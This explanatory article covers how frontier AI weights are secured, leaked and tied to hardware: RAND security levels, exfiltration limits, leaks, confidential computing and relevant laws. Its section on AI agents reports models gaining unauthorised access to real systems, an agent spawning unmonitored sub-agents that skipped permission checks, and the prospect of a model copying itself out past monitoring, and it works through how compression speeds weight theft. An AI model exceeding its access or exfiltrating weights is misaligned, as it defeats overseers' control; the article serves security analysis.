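# Technical and legal controls on who can copy and run frontier AI models

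## What it means to hold, run and copy a model

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computer chips can run as many copies of the model as the chips allow. Developers and governments have tried or proposed various ways to control who can do this. Some would protect the file from theft or tie it to approved hardware. Many developers keep the file on their own machines and sell only the model's answers. Other approaches rely on copyright, trade secrets and licence terms, on export permits, on limits to the supply of chips, or on records that trace where a model came from. Most of the effort concerns frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability of their time.

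A person can copy a model in several senses, so a measure described as a control on "copying AI" may stop one kind of copying but not the others. Telling them apart requires some understanding of what the model file contains and what is needed to run it.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, and three English words make about four tokens. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, and its results depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the stored numbers that the model applies to its input. Models now often have hundreds of billions of weights or more. A comparatively short program, the architecture, sets the order of the steps.

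A program sets a model's weights through training. It starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous body of text, until the model predicts well. Further training on chosen examples turns the result into a usable assistant. Training is expensive. In a study of how AI companies could protect their weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

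Inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers, costs far less than training. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens. This gap explains much of the interest in the weights file. Someone who steals it does not need the data, training chips and research that a rival would need to reproduce a frontier model. The thief needs only chips for inference and the architecture, and may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

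The file does not hold everything its developer knows, though. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short survey of attackers' motives, argues that weights reveal little about the methods that produced them, so a thief gets this model without the recipe for the next one. (He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too.)

### A one-terabyte example

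An instance is one running copy of a model, loaded into the memory of one or more chips. The number of chips depends mainly on the size of the model's file. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has a file of a trillion bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk.

To run the model, the chips must read the weights again for every token. A disk is far too slow for that, so the weights must sit in the chips' own fast memory. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of it, so a terabyte of weights would just about fit on thirteen chips, with little room for the working data stored for each conversation. AI servers usually contain eight chips, so in practice the model needs two servers, or sixteen chips.

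Kimi K2, for example, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters at one byte each, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a set of instructions from the vLLM project, which makes a widely used program for running models. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* lists no setup smaller than sixteen chips for Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes of memory.

Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its weights for any one token, but a machine running it still needs enough memory for all of them. The chipmaker AMD (2026) explains why in its notes on the larger Kimi K3, which has 2.78 trillion parameters. Each token passes through 16 of 896 specialised blocks of weights, but different tokens need different blocks, so all of them have to stay in memory. The number of chips needed depends heavily on the chip. Kimi K3's developer stores most of the weights in about half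 a byte each, which brings the file to 1.56 terabytes, and AMD ran one instance on eight of its own chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory.

One instance can serve many people. In one of vLLM's benchmarks, a sixteen-chip deployment handled sixteen requests at once, and its sample settings allow for hundreds. A single conversation can also move between instances. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as one AI, separates the physical instance, which is hardware running the model, from the "virtual instance", which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. The conversation may matter to someone worried about what an AI said to a user, but anyone trying to limit copies has to count physical instances, because those occupy chips. A company with 16,000 of the 80-gigabyte chips could run a thousand instances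 of the one-terabyte model, all from the same file.

### Four acts that "copying" runs together

A person can obtain the file lawfully, by download or under a licence, or through a break-in or a dishonest employee. RAND treats the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Size is not a large obstacle in itself, though, since a terabyte takes only a little more than two hours to transfer over a connection that sustains one gigabit per second.

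Someone who has a model's weights file still needs chips to load and run it, though chips can be rented. Some proposals would restrict this step. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training so that nobody can run them elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. Related schemes use attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement identifying itself and the software it is running.

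Most people who use a frontier model have inference-only access. They send text to an instance that someone else operates and get text back, while the weights stay with the operator. The operator can refuse requests, log them, close accounts or replace the model.

Finally, a rival can build a different model with similar abilities without copying the original file. It may do so independently or by distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's outputs.

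| Family of controls | Act it chiefly addresses |
|---|---|
| Security against theft | Obtaining the file |
| Weights tied to approved hardware | Loading the file |
| Access through a service only | Obtaining the file, which the operator withholds, and querying, which the operator can screen |
| Copyright, trade secrets and licences | Obtaining and loading the file; contract terms may also forbid training a rival on the answers |
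| Export control | Obtaining the file from abroad, and loading it where the rules also cover chips |
| Limits on chips | Loading the file, by capping the number of instances; also building a rival, since training needs chips too |
| Provenance records | None directly; they help to show afterwards who took or built what |

The differences between the rows matter because stealing a model's weights and training another model on its answers require separate controls. Even a perfect control on one would not prevent the other.

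### Exact copies, altered copies and lookalikes

Someone who has obtained the file may change it, which raises the question of when a changed copy is still the same model.

An exact copy has the same weights, bit for bit. Anyone with both files can check this by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short string of characters, computed from a file, that changes if any part of the file changes.

A compressed copy stores the weights in less space. The usual method, quantization, uses fewer bits for each number, while another, pruning, discards some of the numbers. At half a byte per weight, the one-terabyte file shrinks to half a terabyte. Compression can also reduce the hardware needed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* gives a minimum of eight Nvidia H200 chips for a later Kimi K2 model with four-bit weights, where vLLM lists sixteen for the eight-bit version. Compression changes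 the file's hash, and how much else it changes depends on the measure used. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, with the original. Both the eight-bit and the four-bit versions scored almost exactly 1 on a coarse measure of shared ancestry. On a finer measure of internal structure, the eight-bit version stayed above 0.9 and the four-bit version fell below 0.4.

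A fine-tuned derivative is made by training an existing model's weights further, for example on medical records or to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then trains, compresses or merges them. Using the same architecture or code does not count. A derivative therefore has a clear parent but may behave very differently from it.

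A distilled model, by contrast, can behave much like the original without inheriting any of its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026), a paper on detecting a model's ancestry from its weights, classes a distilled student trained from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher, "even if it mimics the outputs perfectly". That definition is sensible for tracing files, but it does not account for the harm to a developer whose customers switch to the student.

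These categories overlap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models examined in *Who Built This Model?*, started from the weights of an Alibaba model and was then trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1, so it is both a fine-tuned derivative of Alibaba's model and a distilled version of DeepSeek's. A model's category also doesn't determine how close it is to the original. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compared models by the internal pattern associated with refusing a request. It found that quantized versions were closest to their originals and that fine-tuned and merged versions were further away. Pruned and distilled models scored low, even though pruning, like quantization, is a form of compression.

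Only an exact copy is clearly the same model, because it has the same weights, behaviour and origin as the original. In every other case, some of these match and others don't, so whoever writes a law or designs a technical check has to choose which one counts.

### Why some people want control and others resist it

The case for control starts with misuse, because a person who holds the weights can train away a model's safeguards and run it with nobody watching. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a model called GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Governments also worry that rival countries will steal weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that such a theft could erase years of a country's technological advantage, and the developer would lose an asset that cost hundreds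 of millions of dollars. Finally, a company that finds a dangerous fault in a model can switch off its own instances but not anyone else's. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it is hard to keep watch over every copy of a deployed model, and one of the more promising answers they see is to stop the weights from leaving a closely monitored data centre.

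Others think restricting model weights would do more harm than releasing them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, argues that closed models leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers, while open models let outside researchers look for flaws and let customers avoid depending on a single supplier. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that open models would help to sell, which is a reason to read the letter with some care but does not refute it. The letter also concedes that developers cannot recall released weights, which are "beyond the original developer's control". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) doubts that restricting the files can work at all, because weights are easy to distribute, more like encryption software than the centrifuges that enrich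 uranium. It recommends that governments concentrate on the hardware instead.

### Publication, theft and distillation

Any control can look effective while the developer keeps the weights secure. Three events test it, and each leaves different people able to do different things.

A model is published when its developer, or someone else, puts the weights where anyone can download them. It is then an open-weight model, whatever its licence says. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* distinguishes this from a fully open-source model, whose developer also discloses the training data and code. In November 2026 Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as reported in TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and Huawei announced support for running it on Huawei's own chips. After such a release, as RAND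 notes, securing particular copies has no value. A control then works only if it still restrains someone who has already downloaded the weights, lawfully or at least without hindrance. This matters for models close to the frontier, since Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

Theft gives the same file to fewer people. The thief may keep it secret, and may already own a large number of chips. The owner keeps its legal rights but may not know whom to sue, or may be facing a foreign government. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing models from Meta and Mistral. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes reviews that found neither company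 can reliably keep out state hackers. If those reviews are right, theft is still a danger.

A rival can distill a model by training its own on the original's answers, often obtained through ordinary paid accounts. The original weights are never copied, so securing them gives no control over the new model. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American agencies have accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Developers also routinely use distillation to improve their own models, and the signatories of the Microsoft letter ask lawmakers not to treat the two practices as the same.

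## Keeping the weights from being stolen

Weight security means preventing anyone from obtaining a model's weights without the developer's permission. The thief could be an outsider who breaks into the company's network, an employee who copies the file, or an intelligence agency that recruits an employee to do so. Distillation and misuse by paying customers are separate problems.

A model's weights are easier to defend than its architecture, and more valuable to a thief. RAND notes that the architecture is a small piece of information that an engineer can memorize, and that many of the developer's researchers need to know it. The weights fill terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read all of them. Staff can do most of their work through an interface that runs the model without revealing the weights.

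### RAND's five security levels

Most companies and critics now use the scale from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and listed 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as stealing passwords or running malicious code. Others involve bribing staff, breaking into buildings, or tampering with equipment before the company buys it. For each method, RAND looked for evidence that somebody had used it in a real attack. When it found no public evidence, it kept the method only if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several said it had already happened in secret.

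RAND also sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level to match each. A developer at security level 3, or SL3, can probably stop the third group and everyone below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
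| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs, and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

The largest change is between SL3 and SL4. From SL4 up, the attacker can call on a government, which may be able to intercept communications and protect its agents from prosecution.

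RAND's recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights and monitoring the machines that hold them. RAND also recommends giving fewer people access, requiring two of them to approve sensitive operations, and making everyone else use interfaces that resist copying. For SL5, it adds isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

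The levels rest on expert judgement rather than measurement. RAND scored how well each group could carry out each attack by taking a rounded average of experts' estimates, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The groups are also points on a continuum, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a company is at SL3 or slightly below it.

### What the highest level requires

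RAND described the attackers that SL5 should stop, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) begins to specify what a company would have to build to stop them. The draft standard comes from a non-profit task force whose roughly 100 technical members include security engineers from frontier AI companies and specialists from government. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, who do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

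The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it is not asking them to adopt it now. The first version therefore covers the parts that take years to prepare.

The design centres on the "weight enclave", a group of machines in one building that holds the weights and handles all work that needs direct access to them, such as training and inference. These machines may run only software that the company has tested and signed, and nobody may write code on them interactively. The enclaves sit inside a larger network where staff and AI models do research, and this network has no connection to the internet. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave, even if an attacker has taken over the computers inside without being noticed.

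The buildings follow the American government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with shielding against the faint radio signals that computers give off. The rules forbid wireless devices and allow windows only where a safety code requires them. Each entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague, and at least two authorised people must be inside at all times. A company cannot add these features to a finished data centre at short notice.

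The draft calls for AI chips that keep the weights hidden even from the computer they are attached to. Current commercial chips don't meet this requirement, so a company has to persuade chipmakers to add the protection while they are still designing the next chips.

Staff vetting may be especially hard to solve. Thiergart and colleagues set out five tiers of employee, each with deeper checks and closer monitoring than the last, and require one of the most trusted employees to take part in any operation on the weights. They leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough to catch a foreign agent without government help.

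Under the draft, enclaves in different buildings could not connect directly, so a company would have to use encrypted drives for any large transfer of weights. The draft acknowledges that this may rule out training one model across several sites.

A network with no outside connections would also prevent a company from selling access to the model, because the public could not reach it. RAND's study assumed that frontier models have to be available online, but Thiergart and colleagues accept the restriction because they have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more as a researcher than as a product. Anthropic already has a model for internal use only. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on a document the company published in August 2026, this "Model 2" is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic then offered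 to outsiders.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The limit on outgoing data is the easiest of these measures to quantify. If the hardware can send out at most one million bits per second, a one-terabyte file (eight trillion bits) would take eight million seconds, or about 93 days, to leave.

However, a thief can compress the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that weights can be compressed much further than developers normally compress them. Developers need the compressed model to run quickly and well, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with some further training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

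The paper reports compressing weights by 16 to 100 times, and suggests that 160 times may be possible. Those ratios are for weights stored in two bytes each. The one-terabyte model in this example already uses only one byte per weight, so the ratios have to be halved.

| Compression in the paper | Compression of a one-byte-per-weight file | Time to send one terabyte at one megabit per second | Chance of finishing unnoticed, if each day carries a 5% chance of detection |
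|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 93 days | 1% |
| 16 times | 8 times | 12 days | 55% |
| 100 times | 50 times | 44 hours | 91% |
| 160 times | 80 times | 28 hours | 94% |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. The 16-fold figure comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and the true ratio was nearer 14 because the model was compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. Its score on a standard multiple-choice test fell only slightly, from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with seven billion parameters was compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight with much less repair training, and its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%.

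Brown and colleagues based the 160-fold figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals in a 70-billion-parameter model. They did not run full tests of whether the compressed model still worked. They found signs that larger models are easier to compress, which is a reason to take the higher ratios seriously, but a trillion-parameter model is about fourteen times larger than any they tried.

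The last column shows why a limit on data needs monitoring. A slow transfer gives the defender more time, but that helps little if nobody is looking. The 5% is only an illustration. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1% chance of detection per day, and at that rate a thief would finish unnoticed about nine times in ten even if the transfer took the full 93 days. Their model leaves out the possibility that a more active thief is easier to notice.

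A defender could restore the 93 days against 80-fold compression by cutting the flow to 12,500 bits per second. That might be workable for an enclave that sends out only research results, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data, such as discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than everything the enclave has to send out.

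A popular public service fails that condition. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user of a text service receives about 240,000 bits a day. A hundred million users would together receive three terabytes a day, three times the size of the model. Customers would notice if a thief took over all of that traffic, but a limit high enough for the service is still far above one megabit per second. Images would require an even higher limit, since one image per user per day would multiply the total by about fifty.

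The paper recommends strict upload limits anyway, and suggests keeping the machines that hold a language model separate from those that produce images and sound. It also tests three changes to the weights themselves:

- Extra training can make the weights harder to compress, but the gain was only 3% to 10%.
- The developer can keep rearranging the stored numbers, in a way that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so that pieces taken at different times do not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo much of this, although recovering a whole model proved much harder than recovering one layer.
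- A forensic watermark hides a short message in the weights that records which data centre a copy came from and when. Adding one took a tenth of a second on a single chip.

Brown and colleagues favour the watermark because it requires few resources and survived further training of the model. It helps the owner recognise a stolen copy and trace where it came from, but it does not prevent theft. The durability test used only 1.2 million tokens of further training, whereas the compressed models in the same paper needed between 50 million and a billion tokens to repair. The researchers also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

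### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's account, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies' security spending did not match their warnings about risk, and that governments should require them to do more.

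Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, because a judgement as precise as "at or just below" depends on details an outsider cannot see, such as whether the company enforces two-person approval and how many copies of the weights it keeps.

The objection is a weaker answer to the larger charge, because Anthropic has said much the same about itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on weight security. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, says the company designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers.

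Those protections belong to Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which differs from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. SL3 covers attacks by insiders, but ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. The difference could matter a lot, since staff at the cloud companies that host the weights may have some route to them.

The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access to weights, a block on all programs except those on an approved list, and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. Several resemble measures in the SL5 draft, though companies can differ greatly in how strictly they apply the same kind of control. The public version of the report withholds caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work.

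Anthropic also expects its weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, and each gives attackers more places to attack. It also notes that as companies check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes a more attractive way to get the same abilities. A developer that tightens those controls without improving its weight security may lead more attackers to try stealing the weights.

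### Known leaks, thefts and break-ins

The best-known leak was of Meta's LLaMA models, which Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Copies spread quickly, and takedown notices did not stop the spread.

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a compressed model on Hugging Face that performed nearly as well as GPT-4 on some tests. Mistral, a French developer, confirmed the model was its own. Its chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

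The leaked Meta and Mistral weights both seem to have come from someone with permission to hold them. Better defences around either company's own network would have made no difference, because the companies had already shared the weights with outsiders. The risk grows with every outside organisation that receives a copy. In October 2022, by contrast, hackers broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image model appeared online.

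In other incidents, people used a model without authorisation but did not take its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to get a key to several of its models. They had access to one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights or customer data, and that Anthropic closed the route on the day it found out. Closing the route would not have stopped someone who already had the weights.

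Thieves may also want a company's methods. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, recounts how a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. Limits on outgoing data are almost useless against this sort of theft, because a new training technique may fit in a single message. A thief who can afford to train models may also find the technique more useful than the weights, because it will help with the next model too. The SL5 draft lists research secrets among the things to protect, and says that guarding them may require stricter rules for buildings than guarding weights alone.

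It is much harder to say what states have taken. The December reviews concern what a capable state could do, and Faisal's account of them mentions no theft. A state that had stolen weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and a developer that found out might not tell anyone. OpenAI did not disclose the 2023 break-in, and the press reported it more than a year later. A lack of publicly confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that states have not tried or succeeded, and a low security rating does not prove that they have.

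### AI agents among the attackers

RAND's scale measures attackers partly by how many skilled people they have. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, make that number a less reliable guide to what an attacker can do. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They meant no harm and were taking part in a programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws, but a criminal group could be just as small. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have also used agents at various stages of their operations.

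AI agents sometimes attack computer systems without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, Hugging Face suffered an intrusion. thezvi links it to failures at OpenAI and treats it as a case of AI misbehavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic was testing the models with their safeguards against hacking turned off, and a mistake in an outside firm's setup had connected them to the internet.

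The UK AI Security Institute found something similar when it deliberately gave models internet access. In ten of 122 runs of one test, a model took action against real targets, according to ai.rud.is. The institute created these unusual conditions, but the results show that current models can carry out parts of a real attack without a person directing each step.

A developer also runs thousands of agents inside its own network, some of them close to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft has no measures specific to it. A company can lose track of its agents, as an incident in Anthropic's August report shows. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started others that skipped the usual permission checks. None of them was under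 automated monitoring. The company found out because one deleted a large number of computing jobs, apparently by mistake.

Anthropic argues that it would probably catch a model trying to copy itself out. Thezvi is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably catch future models. The incident on the cluster supports this doubt because monitoring cannot catch an agent it does not cover. An advantage of a hardware limit on outgoing data is that it works the same way whether a person or a program is taking the weights.

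### Legal duties to protect weights

Companies first made voluntary promises about weight security. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the risks of their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Laws in Europe and two American states now add some obligations but leave large gaps.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies may sign a code of practice as a way to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers they are defending against, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also keep a register of the devices that hold unreleased weights, encrypt stored copies, and report any serious breach, including theft of weights, to the EU's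 AI Office within five days of learning of it.

The code does not apply this commitment to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible, but open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's figures, so a company's duty to protect a particular model may not last long. The duty also ends if the developer publishes the weights.

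California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. The law does not set a required level of security, so a company can comply with a modest plan if it describes the plan honestly and carries it out.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer would probably not have to report that a foreign government had quietly copied a model and kept it for its own use, which is the kind of theft the public already knows least about.

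New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with fifteen days in most cases under California's law.

### Whether a determined state makes the effort pointless

Some people doubt that these protections are worth the effort. A model is useful only when it runs, and while it runs, its weights must exist somewhere in a form that chips can compute with. A state willing to spend a billion dollars and several years will probably manage to steal them. Even the SL5 draft says only that its measures "could plausibly thwart" such an operation. Security also slows research, so a company that accepts the delay may fall behind less secure competitors.

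This argument is strongest against relying on secrecy for a long time. If public safety depends on no hostile state ever obtaining a model's weights, current security is inadequate, and Anthropic acknowledges this about its own security.

Most potential thieves lack a state's billion-dollar budget. RAND's first three groups include criminals who might sell the weights or post them online, where anyone could download them. Stopping those groups prevents a great deal of harm, even if the developer can't stop the fifth. Even a powerful state can run only so many top-priority operations at once, so theft is less likely if it requires one.

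Delay is also more useful for protecting a model than for protecting most secrets, because models go out of date quickly. A defence can therefore help even if it eventually fails. Suppose a thief starts copying a model on the day of its release, and anyone can download an equally good one four months later. The thief gets about a month's advantage if the copying takes 93 days, but nearly four months' if it takes 28 hours. This is a rough calculation, since four months is an average and a thief might start before the release.

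The same calculation suggests that a state may gain little by stealing a publicly available model. A four-month gap is hard to reconcile with the fear in *AI Security Priorities* of losing years of advantage. Such a loss is more plausible for models that a company keeps to itself, especially if they help build their successors. Outsiders do not know how far ahead those models are, and a thief could use one to speed up its own research. A company can also isolate such a model more easily, because no customers depend on it.

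The case for SL3 seems strong for almost any frontier model, and more spending would probably do the most good in moving from SL3 to SL4. SL5 is harder to justify for a model sold to millions of people, because of the cost and because the current design would take the model offline. The case for SL5 is much stronger for internal models that speed up AI research, and it takes so long to prepare for that companies cannot wait until they are sure they need it.

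None of these measures can recover a working copy of the weights once a thief has it. Some engineers therefore want to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can run them, which would leave a thief unable to use a stolen file.

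## Tying weights to approved hardware

Developers can easily encrypt weights on a disk, but running a frontier model on encrypted weights is impractical, so a machine has to decrypt them before inference begins. Anyone who controls that machine could then copy them. Engineers have tried to prevent this by allowing decryption only on approved machines and inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip whose contents the machine's owner and operator cannot read. The industry calls this confidential computing.

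### How the key reaches the machine

Suppose a developer wants to run its one-terabyte model in another company's data centre. The process has five steps, and each requires the developer to trust somebody.

1. The developer encrypts the file with a random key and sends it to the data centre. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, a blog post from a software company, describes the encrypted package as inert until it reaches a verified machine. The unencrypted original still exists, so the developer has to trust everyone who can reach it.
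2. The data centre's processor contains a private key that ordinary software cannot read. The developer trusts the chipmaker to protect the secrets behind such keys and to vouch only for genuine chips.
3. When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs a statement that gives the hash and the processor's identity. This is attestation. It is only as reliable as the processor's built-in software, which does the measuring and signing.
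4. A key server checks the signature and compares the statement with a policy, such as a list of approved programs. Whoever controls the policy can admit any machine. The developer also has to trust the people who wrote the approved programs, because attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe.
5. If the statement passes, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected environment can open, and the machine decrypts the weights there. From then on, the developer relies on the hardware to keep everyone else out, including the data centre's own administrators.

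A large model does most of its computing on AI chips (GPUs), which have a protected mode and produce their own statements. The key server has to check the GPU's statement as well as the main processor's. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) points out that attesting the main processor does not verify the accelerator attached to it. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, the protected software on the main processor has full power to configure the GPU, so a break-in there puts the GPU at risk too. The AI chips that the SL5 draft calls for would remove this dependence on the main processor.

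Customers may also want proof, because the same machine processes their questions. Cohere, an AI developer, offers such a service. Its *Security Model* warns that without confidential computing, the company supplying the computers could read anything in their memory.

Some designs need no key server, such as the one *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes for phones and other small devices. The developer uses one device's public key to encrypt the model's key together with a hash identifying the app that may use it. Only that device can recover the model's key, and only for that app. This works without a network connection, but with no server handling key requests, the developer can't refuse later ones.

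Anyone can still copy the encrypted file, because these controls restrict only running it. A developer could use the key server to limit the number of instances, for example by approving two machines and refusing a third. The server cannot take back a key it has sent, so a time limit works only if the software on the approved machine deletes the key when the time is up.

### Four designs and their costs

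| Design | How it ties the weights to hardware | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment on current chips | Only an attested machine gets the key | About 1–3% for well-configured inference, 10–13% for training | On sale |
| Secure weight module | A sealed device stores the weights and does all the computing | Target of under 10%, so far unmeasured | Several years from production |
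| Hardware-locked model | The weights work properly only with a key inside the device | Special hardware and a specially prepared model | Research, with one scheme already undermined |
| Weights in silicon | The chip's circuits contain the weights | A new chip for each new model | Early |

The measured performance overhead of trusted execution environments depends more on the software than on the chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a slowdown of less than 10% on Nvidia's H100, and less still when the chip processed more text at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200, with high overhead for small batches. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured an overhead of 1–3% for well-configured inference but 30–40% for standard, unadapted software.

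Asad and Grunseid trace the difference to communication, since the GPU's own calculations run at almost full speed. Each command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection on and 3.45 with it off. In a simplified test that sent about 181 commands at each step, protection made the work 2.4 times slower. When the researchers bundled those commands, the slowdown fell to 4%.

The low figures deserve some caution. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. They also used a single server, whose eight chips have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. That is enough for the one-terabyte model, but larger models may need several servers, and the researchers did not measure the effect on speed in that case. An operator may also need spare capacity at busy times. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under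 Intel TDX* (2026) found that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on.

*AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to their public services. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that most inference still runs without confidential computing, and that using it usually adds a delay of 10–20%.

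*AI Security Priorities* notes that even the best trusted execution environments depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A secure weight module would replace this arrangement with a single sealed device that has no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. It would hold the weights in write-once memory, and would accept requests and return answers through a narrow interface. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything else. Because the device would be so simple, engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that some kinds of leak are impossible. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary processor.

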